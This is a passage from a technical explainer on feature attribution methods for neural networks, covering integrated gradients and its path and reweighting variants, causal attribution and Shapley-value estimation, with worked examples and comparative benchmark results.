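- Conditional (or observational): v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where they come only from cases that share the values x_S.

In general the two agree only if the features are independent.

The difference is clearest when one feature copies another. Let f = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two Shapley values sum to 0.5. Each is the feature's average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under marginal removal, adding x₂ never changes the output, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Under conditional removal, the first feature added determines the other, so it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes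 first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.25.

The copy need not be exact. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers an x₂ that matches x₁ with probability p. The conditional score of x₂ at (1, 1) is then (p − 0.5)/2, which is 0.2 for p = 0.9. Its marginal score is still 0.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal removal on causal grounds. Observing that x₂ is 1 tells us something about x₁, but setting the network's second input to 1 doesn't change its first input, and an explanation of the network concerns the effect of setting its inputs. The paper notes that the theory behind SHAP, a software package for Shapley attributions, uses conditional expectations, while the software approximates them with marginal ones. It argues that the marginal version is the correct one and that attempts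 to "improve" it are misguided.

The usual objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the network on impossible inputs. This doesn't matter for a function as simple as f = x₁, but a deep network may behave arbitrarily on such inputs because training doesn't constrain it there. Conditional removal avoids such inputs in principle, but it requires estimates of the conditional distributions. These are hard to obtain with many features, so the usual shortcut is to assume a convenient distribution such as the normal.

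Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit under conditional removal because it correlates with the inputs. This is wrong as an account of the model, but it could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature its developers deliberately excluded, such as a protected characteristic.

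Their main evidence for marginal removal comes from a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score, replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order, and found that the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost inevitable because the model was a logistic regression, for which the marginal score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its mean.

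To test conditional removal, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000 plus noise, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did. But the marginal scores also improved when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. So a researcher who wants to learn about the data can change the model instead of the removal method.

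### Routing credit along a causal graph

Conditional removal splits the credit between copies regardless of which one caused the other. If the user knows the causal structure, causal integrated gradients (CIG, an abbreviation it shares with contrastive integrated gradients) can use it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lets each feature's position on the path depend on the features that cause it. The chain rule then splits a feature's score into a direct effect and an indirect effect through its descendants.

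Suppose f = x₂, and x₁ causes x₂, which copies it exactly. Marginal removal gives all the credit to x₂, conditional removal splits it equally, and causal integrated gradients give it all to x₁. The causal scores are still complete, but they deliberately violate the dummy axiom by crediting x₁, which f doesn't depend on. In practice the copying is imperfect, so a second model learns to predict each feature from its causes, and whatever it can't predict counts as the feature's own direct effect.

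Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, comparing its rankings with the true effect of intervening on each feature. The two correlated almost perfectly for features with no causes of their own. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours, compared with minutes for the new method. Ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Both causal methods were given the true causal equations, which are not available in real applications.

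Michiels and colleagues also trained a network on real data to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal, and took the causal graph from a database of known gene interactions. Their method ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. But ordinary integrated gradients were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. The new method moves credit upstream by design, so it does well when the upstream genes are the ones being sought. Adding false links to the graph did little harm, but the method did worse when links were missing or reversed. The researchers advise against using it to debug a model, since a gene can score highly even if the network doesn't use it.

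## Integrating gradients along a path

Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. This makes the scores complete, but maps of photographs often still look grainy. Researchers have tried to reduce the grain by choosing another path from the baseline to the input, or by changing how they divide the credit at each step.

### Why the scores add up

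Take again the output along the line, g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in g is the integral of its slope:

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, with every derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′). The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't depend on α, so it comes out of the integral, and each feature is left with its own term:

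IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

This is the integrated gradient of feature i. Completeness follows directly, because the terms are the pieces of f(x) − f(x′) and so add up to it. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference between input and baseline, 2, gives the correct score of 1.

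Sundararajan and colleagues require f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. The method fails for functions with jumps. If f is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 beyond it, the slope is 0 wherever it exists, so the integrated gradient across the jump is 0 although the output rises by 1. This rules out decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps.

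A line that runs entirely along a kink can also cause trouble. The function f = max(x₁, x₂) has no well-defined gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but software returns one because it sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0. A network that computes the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) therefore gives the whole score to x₁, and one that computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives it all to x₂. Implementation invariance fails, although both sets of scores sum to the change in f. This exact case is unlikely with photographs but could occur in a table with duplicated columns.

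The derivation works for any smooth curve γ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input. The score of feature i is then

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′ is the rate at which the feature changes. Every such path method is complete, but different paths can give different scores. For f = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ nothing and x₂ everything, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line for its simplicity and because it treats symmetric features alike.

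### Steps and numerical error

In practice, a sum over m points replaces the integral:

1. Compute the points x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.
2. Compute the gradient of the output at each point.
3. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′), and increase m if they are too far apart.

These points are the right endpoints of m equal intervals. With m = 10, the saturation example has points at x = 0.2, 0.4, …, 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, including the one at the kink, x = 1. The average slope is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, so a fifth of the output change is missing. If the points are instead the interval midpoints, x = 0.1, 0.3, …, 1.9, the slope is 1 at five of them and the score is exactly 1.0. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left-endpoint and right-endpoint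 sums, gives 0.9.

The midpoint rule did well here because the kink happened to fall on the border between two intervals. With 11 midpoints, one falls on the kink and the score drops to 0.91. For a smooth function, the error of the midpoint and trapezoidal rules is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, while the error of endpoint sums is inversely proportional to the number of steps. A ReLU network's gradient jumps along the line, and near each jump even the midpoint rule can be wrong by half a step, so doubling the steps only about halves the worst error. More elaborate rules such as Gauss–Legendre quadrature also depend on smoothness for most of their accuracy.

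Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which they attribute to the network being highly nonlinear. They recommend using the sum check to decide whether the number of steps, m, is large enough.

However, the sum can be right when the individual scores are wrong, because errors of opposite sign cancel. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to compute the integral exactly and used it to measure the errors in the scores for three classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every test image, they chose the number of samples at which the scores approximately passed the sum check. The scores still had a mean relative error of 25–45%. They used left endpoints, where the 2017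 formula uses right endpoints, but the two sums differ only in the first and last gradients, each divided by m. The trapezoidal rule gave higher accuracy with fewer samples.

The sum check is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A stricter test is to double the number of steps and see whether the map itself changes.

### Exact integration for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so the points where units switch divide a line into segments on which the gradient is constant. The exact method multiplies the gradient on each segment by the segment's length and adds the results, which gives the integral without error.

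To find the switching points, Sotoudeh and Thakur go through the network layer by layer. Suppose the input to a ReLU layer runs from Q to R. Unit i switches where its value crosses zero, at

α = −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm sorts these crossings, cuts the line at each one, and passes the pieces on to the next layer, which may cut them further.

Their example is a small network for loan applications, with an approval score of ReLU(−1.7a + b + 3), where a is the applicant's age in years and b is income in thousands of dollars. Take a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 as the baseline and the same person at 30, earning $50,000, as the input. The value inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. Before that point both slopes are 0, and after it they are −1.7 and 1. The exact integrated gradients are

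- age: 10 × (2/3) × (−1.7) = −11.3
- income: 20 × (2/3) × 1 = 13.3

and they add up to the score's rise from 0 to 2.

In the worst case, the number of pieces grows as dˡ for l ReLU layers of d units each. In practice most units never switch along a given line, and the algorithm often finished within seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. It also handles convolutions, max pooling and batch normalisation. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), whose software tool *SyReNN* extends the approach from lines to two-dimensional regions, noted that nearly all the leading image classifiers supplied with PyTorch were piecewise linear.

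That has become less true. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, and four of the six ImageNet classifiers in their main tests use them. The exact method doesn't apply to smooth activations, attention, LayerNorm or a softmax output. For a piecewise-linear network, it is still a good way to find how many samples the approximate method needs.

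### Cost and early uses

Each step requires a forward pass and a backward pass, so a map with 200 steps needs 200 of each, plus one forward pass at the baseline for the sum check. The points on a straight line are known in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. Myana and colleagues measured 1.6 milliseconds per step for ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier, on an A100, a processor common in data centres. At that rate, 200 steps take about a third of a second. Explaining several outputs multiplies the number of backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues explained each token of a translated sentence separately, so a ten-token sentence at 1,000 steps would take 10,000 backward passes.

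Completeness lets the user add up the scores for groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, and found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

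They also explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But the negative scores mean that brightening the interior pixels from black to their actual values lowered the output on average along the line, not that the network ignored them.

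### Flat and noisy stretches

Integrated gradients give equal weight to every part of the line, including parts where the output hardly changes. For photographs scaled up from black, these parts include the plateau at the end and, as Myana and colleagues found with 100 ImageNet images, a flat stretch at the start. On the plateau, the features' contributions add up to nearly zero at each step, but individual contributions can still be large if they have opposite signs.

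A function with three features shows the arithmetic:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃.

Along the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the effects of x₂ and x₃ cancel, and the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first fifth and then stays constant. The integrated gradients are 1, 3 and −3. Their absolute values sum to 7, and 4.8 of that, more than two thirds, comes from the part of the line where the output doesn't change.

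In a photograph, slopes on the plateau can change sign from one pixel to the next, and the map is then speckled with positive and negative scores, often far from the object. This explains how, in the 2020 study of saturation, maps for the whole line could resemble those for the plateau alone. The output can also change erratically along the line. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) plots the class probability along a straight line for a photograph of a retriever, and the plot shows sudden spikes.

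The sum check can't detect any of this, because the contributions cancel. A user can detect it without computing extra gradients, by saving the gradients at each step and drawing one map for the steep stretch and another for the plateau. The map for the steep stretch is itself a complete attribution for the dimmed image at which the output levels off. Another warning sign is a total of absolute scores much larger than the change in output, as in the example, where the total is 7 and the change is 1.

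But such scores aren't necessarily noise. In the example, x₂ and x₃ have strong, opposite effects, and resetting only x₂ to 0 would lower the output by 3. Their scores would be the same along any other path. If f is a sum of functions of single features, f = Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ), then every path gives feature i a score of hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ), by the same theorem that proves completeness. The path matters only for effects that depend on several features together. Deep networks have many such effects, so a new path can change a map considerably, but this changes the comparison the map represents rather than correcting a numerical error. Sarpong and Commey list the path among five choices that determine what an attribution means.

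### Paths through blurred images

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur, so large shapes appear before fine detail. The straight line from black includes all the fine detail from the first step, at low contrast.

The scores still add up to a difference in the model's output, but that difference is measured from the blurred copy rather than from a black image. Like other methods that use blurred baselines, Blur IG is biased towards edges, and in Kim and colleagues' tests its maps mostly highlighted outlines. Each step also requires a large Gaussian blur, which raised the time per step from 1.6 to 9.4 milliseconds in Myana and colleagues' measurements.

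### Paths that depend on the network

Guided IG, published by Kapishnikov and colleagues in 2021, avoids regions with large gradients. At each step it computes the gradient and moves only the features with the smallest slopes towards their final values. Features with steep slopes stay fixed until their slopes flatten or no other features are left to move. Kim and colleagues used the setting in which 10% of the features move at a time.

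The method remains complete and still gives a score of zero to features the network ignores. It loses linearity because each function has its own path, so the scores for a sum of two networks may not equal the sum of their separate scores. Each step either selects a feature or leaves it out, so a tiny change in the image can put a pixel in a different group and change the map abruptly. The steps can't run in parallel because each point depends on the gradient at the previous one. Myana and colleagues measured 31.7 milliseconds per step, 20 times as long as integrated gradients. They also object that steering away from large gradients discards useful information along with the noise.

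IG2, which Zhuo and Ge proposed in 2024, instead builds the path through repeated gradient updates that follow steep slopes, so that less of the path lies on plateaus. The updates also produce the baseline, so the scores add up to a different total from those of integrated gradients with a black baseline, and the two maps explain different comparisons. Adversarial gradient integration, from 2021, similarly starts from altered images that the network assigns to other classes and follows the steepest route from there. Like Guided IG, both methods give up linearity and must compute their steps in order.

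Salient manipulation paths (SAMP), a method from a 2024 paper by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, searches at random for a path that concentrates credit on as few features as possible. It follows one path that removes influential pixels and another that inserts them. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it took an average of 2,040 steps and about 12 seconds per image, compared with roughly one second for integrated gradients.

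SAMP looks for a path that concentrates the credit on a few pixels, but finding one shows only that such a path exists. The scores from any path add up to the change in the network's output, and another path may spread the credit widely for the same network. Concentration also makes a map easier to read and tends to help in tests that delete the top pixels, whether or not the network's decision depends on only a few pixels.

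### Paths on a learned data manifold

A straight path from baseline to input can pass through images unlike anything in most training sets, such as a photograph at 10% brightness or an even blend of two unrelated images. Manifold methods are designed to keep the path among realistic inputs. They use a separate generative network, usually a variational autoencoder, trained to compress inputs into short codes and reconstruct them. Enhanced integrated gradients, developed in 2020 for a study of how cells splice RNA, draw a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input, then decode each point on it. Manifold integrated gradients, introduced in 2024, replace that line with a geodesic, the shortest curve when distances account for how the decoder stretches the space.

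The map now depends on a second network as well as the one under study. The autoencoder also reconstructs images imperfectly, so unless the method corrects for this, the path ends at the reconstruction and the scores explain the output there instead of at the input. Detail that the autoencoder can't reproduce receives no attribution, even if the classifier relies on it.

Kim and colleagues found little benefit from the manifold methods. On ImageNet, both scored within 0.01 of ordinary integrated gradients on all three classifiers. This may be because it is hard to train an autoencoder on such varied photographs, rather than because the idea is flawed. Newer versions use diffusion models, which generate more realistic images, or combine the manifold with Guided IG's choice of features.

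### Spectral IG

Kim and colleagues' own method, Spectral IG, also adds coarse structure before detail, but needs neither a generative network nor repeated decisions along the way. It applies a singular value decomposition to the difference between the input and the baseline. For each colour channel, this writes the grid of pixel differences as a sum of simple patterns,

x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

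where each pattern is the product of a column profile u and a row profile v, and the strengths σ are in descending order. The first k patterns form the best approximation to the difference, in squared error, that any k such patterns can achieve.

The path introduces the strong patterns first. Pattern i begins to appear at

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and reaches full strength at sᵢ + ω. The setting ω controls how far the patterns overlap. At ω = 1 they all grow together and the path is the straight line, while near 0 they appear one after another. Kim and colleagues use 0.4. The decomposition adds little to the cost: 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for integrated gradients.

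The path doesn't depend on the network, so Spectral IG satisfies linearity as well as completeness, the dummy condition and implementation invariance. Kim and colleagues also prove that if mirroring an image or rotating it by 90 degrees never changes the network's output, the attribution map mirrors or rotates with the image.

This is weaker than the symmetry axiom, which Spectral IG fails. Take an image of two by two pixels, with three white pixels (1), a black one (0) at the bottom right, and a black baseline. The strongest pattern alone gives

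| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

and the other pattern corrects these values to 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the network multiplies the two top pixels. They have equal values and equal roles, and the straight line gives each of them 0.5. If the patterns appear strictly one after the other, the left pixel gets 0.28 and the right one 0.72. The path also takes the top left pixel beyond white, outside the valid range, and turns the black pixel grey before it returns to black. That detour means a black pixel can receive a score even with a black baseline.

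### How the paths compare

Kim and colleagues compared the methods with a measure called DiffID. They added pixels to an image in order of their scores and recorded the confidence of the classifier, then did the same while deleting pixels. DiffID is the average confidence during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. These are some of their results for ImageNet and for two smaller collections, photographs of pet breeds and of flowers:

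| Method | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, InceptionV3 | Pets, ResNet18 | Flowers, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 | 0.238 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Enhanced IG (manifold) | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 | 0.342 | 0.187 |
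| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.359 | 0.174 |
| IG2 | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 | 0.466 | 0.275 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

Spectral IG leads on all three ImageNet classifiers, but Blur IG beats it on pets with ResNet18, and both SAMP and Blur IG beat it on flowers. IG2 does much better than integrated gradients on ImageNet with VGG16 but is almost useless on flowers with ResNet18. Spectral IG also did well in other kinds of tests. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in an average of 66.9% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 64.8% for Blur IG.

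Much of the advantage over integrated gradients comes from the baseline, though. Integrated gradients, Guided IG and Spectral IG started from black in the main comparison, while Blur IG started from a blurred image. In a separate test on 500 ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues varied the baseline:

| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
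| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy nearly doubles the straight line's score and reduces Spectral IG's lead from 0.189 to 0.010. With the mean colour as the baseline, Guided IG comes first. Kim and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that Spectral IG is robust to the baseline, but it also means that the new path offers little benefit to someone who already uses a blurred baseline.

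The results also depend on ω. With ResNet18 on the pets dataset, raising ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below the score for the straight-line path. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG approached the performance of integrated gradients only when the overlap was large. This makes sense because the strongest patterns in a table of word vectors needn't be comparable to the large shapes in a photograph.

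The older methods ranked differently in Myana and colleagues' tests. Guided IG did worse than integrated gradients in the deletion test on all six of their ImageNet classifiers, three of them Transformers, but better on all three of Kim and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers. Blur IG beat integrated gradients in the insertion test on only three of the six. Both groups used 200 steps, but their classifiers and versions of the tests differed, and each group was evaluating its own new method. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of paths.

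### Reweighting the steps

A new path leaves the rule for each step unchanged. Other methods keep the path and change that rule. Let δf be the change in output over one short step, gᵢ the slope for feature i, and dᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrated gradients give feature i the share

gᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ

of δf. The shares add up to 1, but some can be negative and others far larger than 1. On a plateau the denominator is near zero and the shares become enormous, which is how a step that hardly changes the output can leave large scores behind.

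Important direction gradient integration, or IDGI, which Yang, Wang and Bilgic proposed in 2023, uses the share

gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

instead. All these shares lie between 0 and 1, so no feature can receive more than δf itself, and a step on a plateau contributes almost nothing. In the earlier function, min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃, the slopes on the steep stretch are 5, 3 and −3. Their squares are 25, 9 and 9, so the scores are 25/43 = 0.58 for x₁ and 9/43 = 0.21 for each of the other two. They add up to 1, and the plateau adds nothing.

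But x₃ now has a positive score even though increasing it always lowers the output. Squaring removes the sign of the slope and leaves only the sign of δf. IDGI also violates linearity, and it disagrees with the natural answer even for linear models. For f = x₁ − 0.5x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the contributions are 1 and −0.5, but IDGI gives 0.4 and 0.1.

The share no longer includes dᵢ either. This helps with photographs, because a black pixel can receive credit when the baseline is black. It is a problem for a table of personal data, because the result depends on the units. Recording a height in centimetres instead of metres divides its slope by 100 and its squared slope by 10,000. Integrated gradients don't change, because dᵢ is multiplied by 100 when gᵢ is divided by 100.

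Myana and colleagues found that IDGI did better than integrated gradients in the insertion and deletion tests on all six ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet101, its insertion score was 0.492, compared with 0.395 for integrated gradients. They also turned the maps into outlines of the object and measured their overlap with outlines drawn by people, where 1 would be a perfect match. IDGI did worse on this measure for all six classifiers, scoring 0.02 on ResNet101 compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients. Squaring probably explains both results, because it concentrates a map on a few pixels, which can be enough to change the classifier's output but cover little of the object.

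Entropy-regularised IG, Myana and colleagues' own method, puts the squared slopes through a softmax:

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

They derive this from a principle of maximum entropy. Of all the ways to divide δf that put a required average weight on large squared slopes, this one is the closest to equal shares. As τ approaches 0, the feature with the steepest slope gets all of δf, and when τ is very large, all features get equal shares. Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3. They want a map that stays the same when the image changes imperceptibly, and they prove that the part of the map's change due to the weights has an upper bound proportional to 1/τ. Each step takes 2.0 milliseconds, 25% longer than a step of integrated gradients.

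The scores add up, but the method breaks the dummy condition: exp(0) is 1, so a feature with no effect still gets a share. For f = x₁ with an irrelevant second feature, and τ = 3, the shares are 58% for x₁ and 42% for the irrelevant feature. If the output were ten times as large, f = 10x₁, the irrelevant feature would get almost nothing. How the method divides credit therefore depends on the scale of the output.

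Myana and colleagues tested the method on eleven classifiers, using ImageNet and the same collection of pets. In the insertion and deletion tests, it performed about as well as the best competing method, scoring 0.44% better on ImageNet and 0.40% worse on pets. Its overlap with hand-drawn outlines was better by 28% and 20% on average, but still low. On ResNet101 it was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for SmoothGrad. The largest reported gain was in stability. When they added small random changes to ImageNet photographs, the maps changed about 55 times less than those of the next best method.

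Equal shares would produce much of that stability by themselves. A map that gave every pixel the same score would change only when f(x) − f(x′) changed, and would tell the user nothing. When the squared slopes are small compared with τ, each pixel's share is approximately

(1/n)(1 + (gᵢ² − average of gⱼ²)/τ),

which is an equal share plus a slight ripple. The reported noise levels suggest that most pixels were in this situation. They correspond to fluctuations of at most about 4 billionths between neighbouring pixels, while an equal share of an output change of 1 over a 224 × 224 image is about 20 millionths per pixel. The ripple follows the squared slopes, as IDGI does, which would explain why the two methods order the pixels about equally well. In Myana and colleagues' own experiments, the noise measure kept improving as τ grew, even after the maps had become worse at finding the important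 pixels. They warn that a stable map needn't be a faithful one.

They also tried multiplying each share by the sign of the slope. This raised the overlap with the outlines from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but lowered insertion scores by between 0.04 and 0.30. Because the signed shares no longer add up to 1, the attribution scores no longer add up to the change in output.

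## Averaging over subsets of features with Shapley values

Path methods move all the features gradually from the baseline to the input. A feature's Shapley value is instead the effect of switching that feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step, averaged over the possible states of the other features. Computing it requires only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works for decision trees and other discontinuous models.

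### The value of a coalition

The value v(S) of a coalition S is the network's output when the features in S keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values, or the average output if the user fills the gaps by marginal or conditional removal. When feature i joins, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

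φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i. To see where the weight comes from, suppose the features join one at a time in random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! have exactly the features of S before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders. Each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 has the same total weight, 1/n, because i is equally likely to take any place in the order.

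Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0). The three features form eight coalitions:

| Features present | Input to the network | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Adding x₁ to the empty coalition or to {x₃} does not change the value. Adding it to {x₂} or to {x₂, x₃} raises the value by 1. These two coalitions have weights 1/6 and 1/3, so φ₁ = 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. By symmetry, φ₂ is also 1/2. Adding x₃ always raises the value by 1, so φ₃ = 1. The scores sum to 2, which is the total change in output.

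*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the change in output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. The proof covers only scores that depend solely on the coalition values, so it does not cover integrated gradients, which also use points between the baseline and the input.

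Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, argue from a similar list that includes continuity, which requires nearly identical inputs to get nearly identical scores. Integrated gradients can violate continuity where the function has a kink. For f = max(x₁, x₂) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give scores of 1 and 0 at the input (1, 0.99), but 0 and 1 at (0.99, 1). The Shapley values only change from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. For smooth functions, however, even this longer list doesn't rule out integrated gradients.

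### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input and records how far the output falls, which takes only n + 1 evaluations for n features. Deng and colleagues place it in the same family as the Shapley value because both are weighted sums of marginal contributions. Occlusion puts all the weight on the largest coalition, which contains every other feature.

In the example, removing any single feature lowers the output from 2 to 1, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. These scores sum to 3, although removing all three features lowers the output by only 2. Occlusion counts the product x₁x₂ twice because removing either x₁ or x₂ eliminates it.

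Removing one feature at a time can also undercount. For f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so both features get 0, while their Shapley values are 1/2 each. The same could happen with a photograph of two dogs if either dog alone is enough for the classifier to output "dog".

Occlusion still correctly measures how the output would change if only one feature were missing, but its scores can't serve as shares of the output unless the features act independently.

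### The number of evaluations

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, or 1,048,576 for 20 features. At one millisecond each, evaluating them all would take 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Explaining one feature requires the same evaluations as explaining all of them. Averaging over 100 reference inputs instead of using a single baseline takes 100 times as long. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features, but even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.

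### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator averages over a random sample of orders instead of all n! of them:

1. Put the features in random order.
2. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in that order.
3. Record how much each switch changes the output.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's changes.

In the example, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives scores of 0, 1 and 1, while x₂, x₁, x₃ gives 1, 0 and 1. A random order is equally likely to give x₁ a score of 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many evaluations.

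With a fixed baseline, the scores from each order add up exactly to the change in output, because the intermediate values cancel. So the sum check that helps with integrated gradients can't reveal sampling error in Shapley estimates. To detect this error, a user has to repeat the estimate with new orders and compare the results.

Pairing each order with its reverse often reduces the error. For any two features, each then joins after the other in exactly one of the two orders. If features interact only in pairs, as in the example, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values.

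### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains all the scores together from a regression. It builds on LIME, an earlier method that switches random subsets of features off and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make such a regression return Shapley values. It minimises

Σ_S π(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ φᵢ]²,

where the inner sum covers the features in S, v(∅) is the value of the empty coalition, and

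π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so in practice the software instead constrains the scores to sum to the total change in output.

For three features, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. In the example, symmetry gives φ₁ = φ₂ = a, and the constraint then gives φ₃ = 2 − 2a. The squared errors sum to 2a² + 2(2a − 1)² + 2(a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 1/2, so the coefficients are again 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The fit is poor, missing four of the six values by 1/2, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce a product. The coefficients are still the exact Shapley values.

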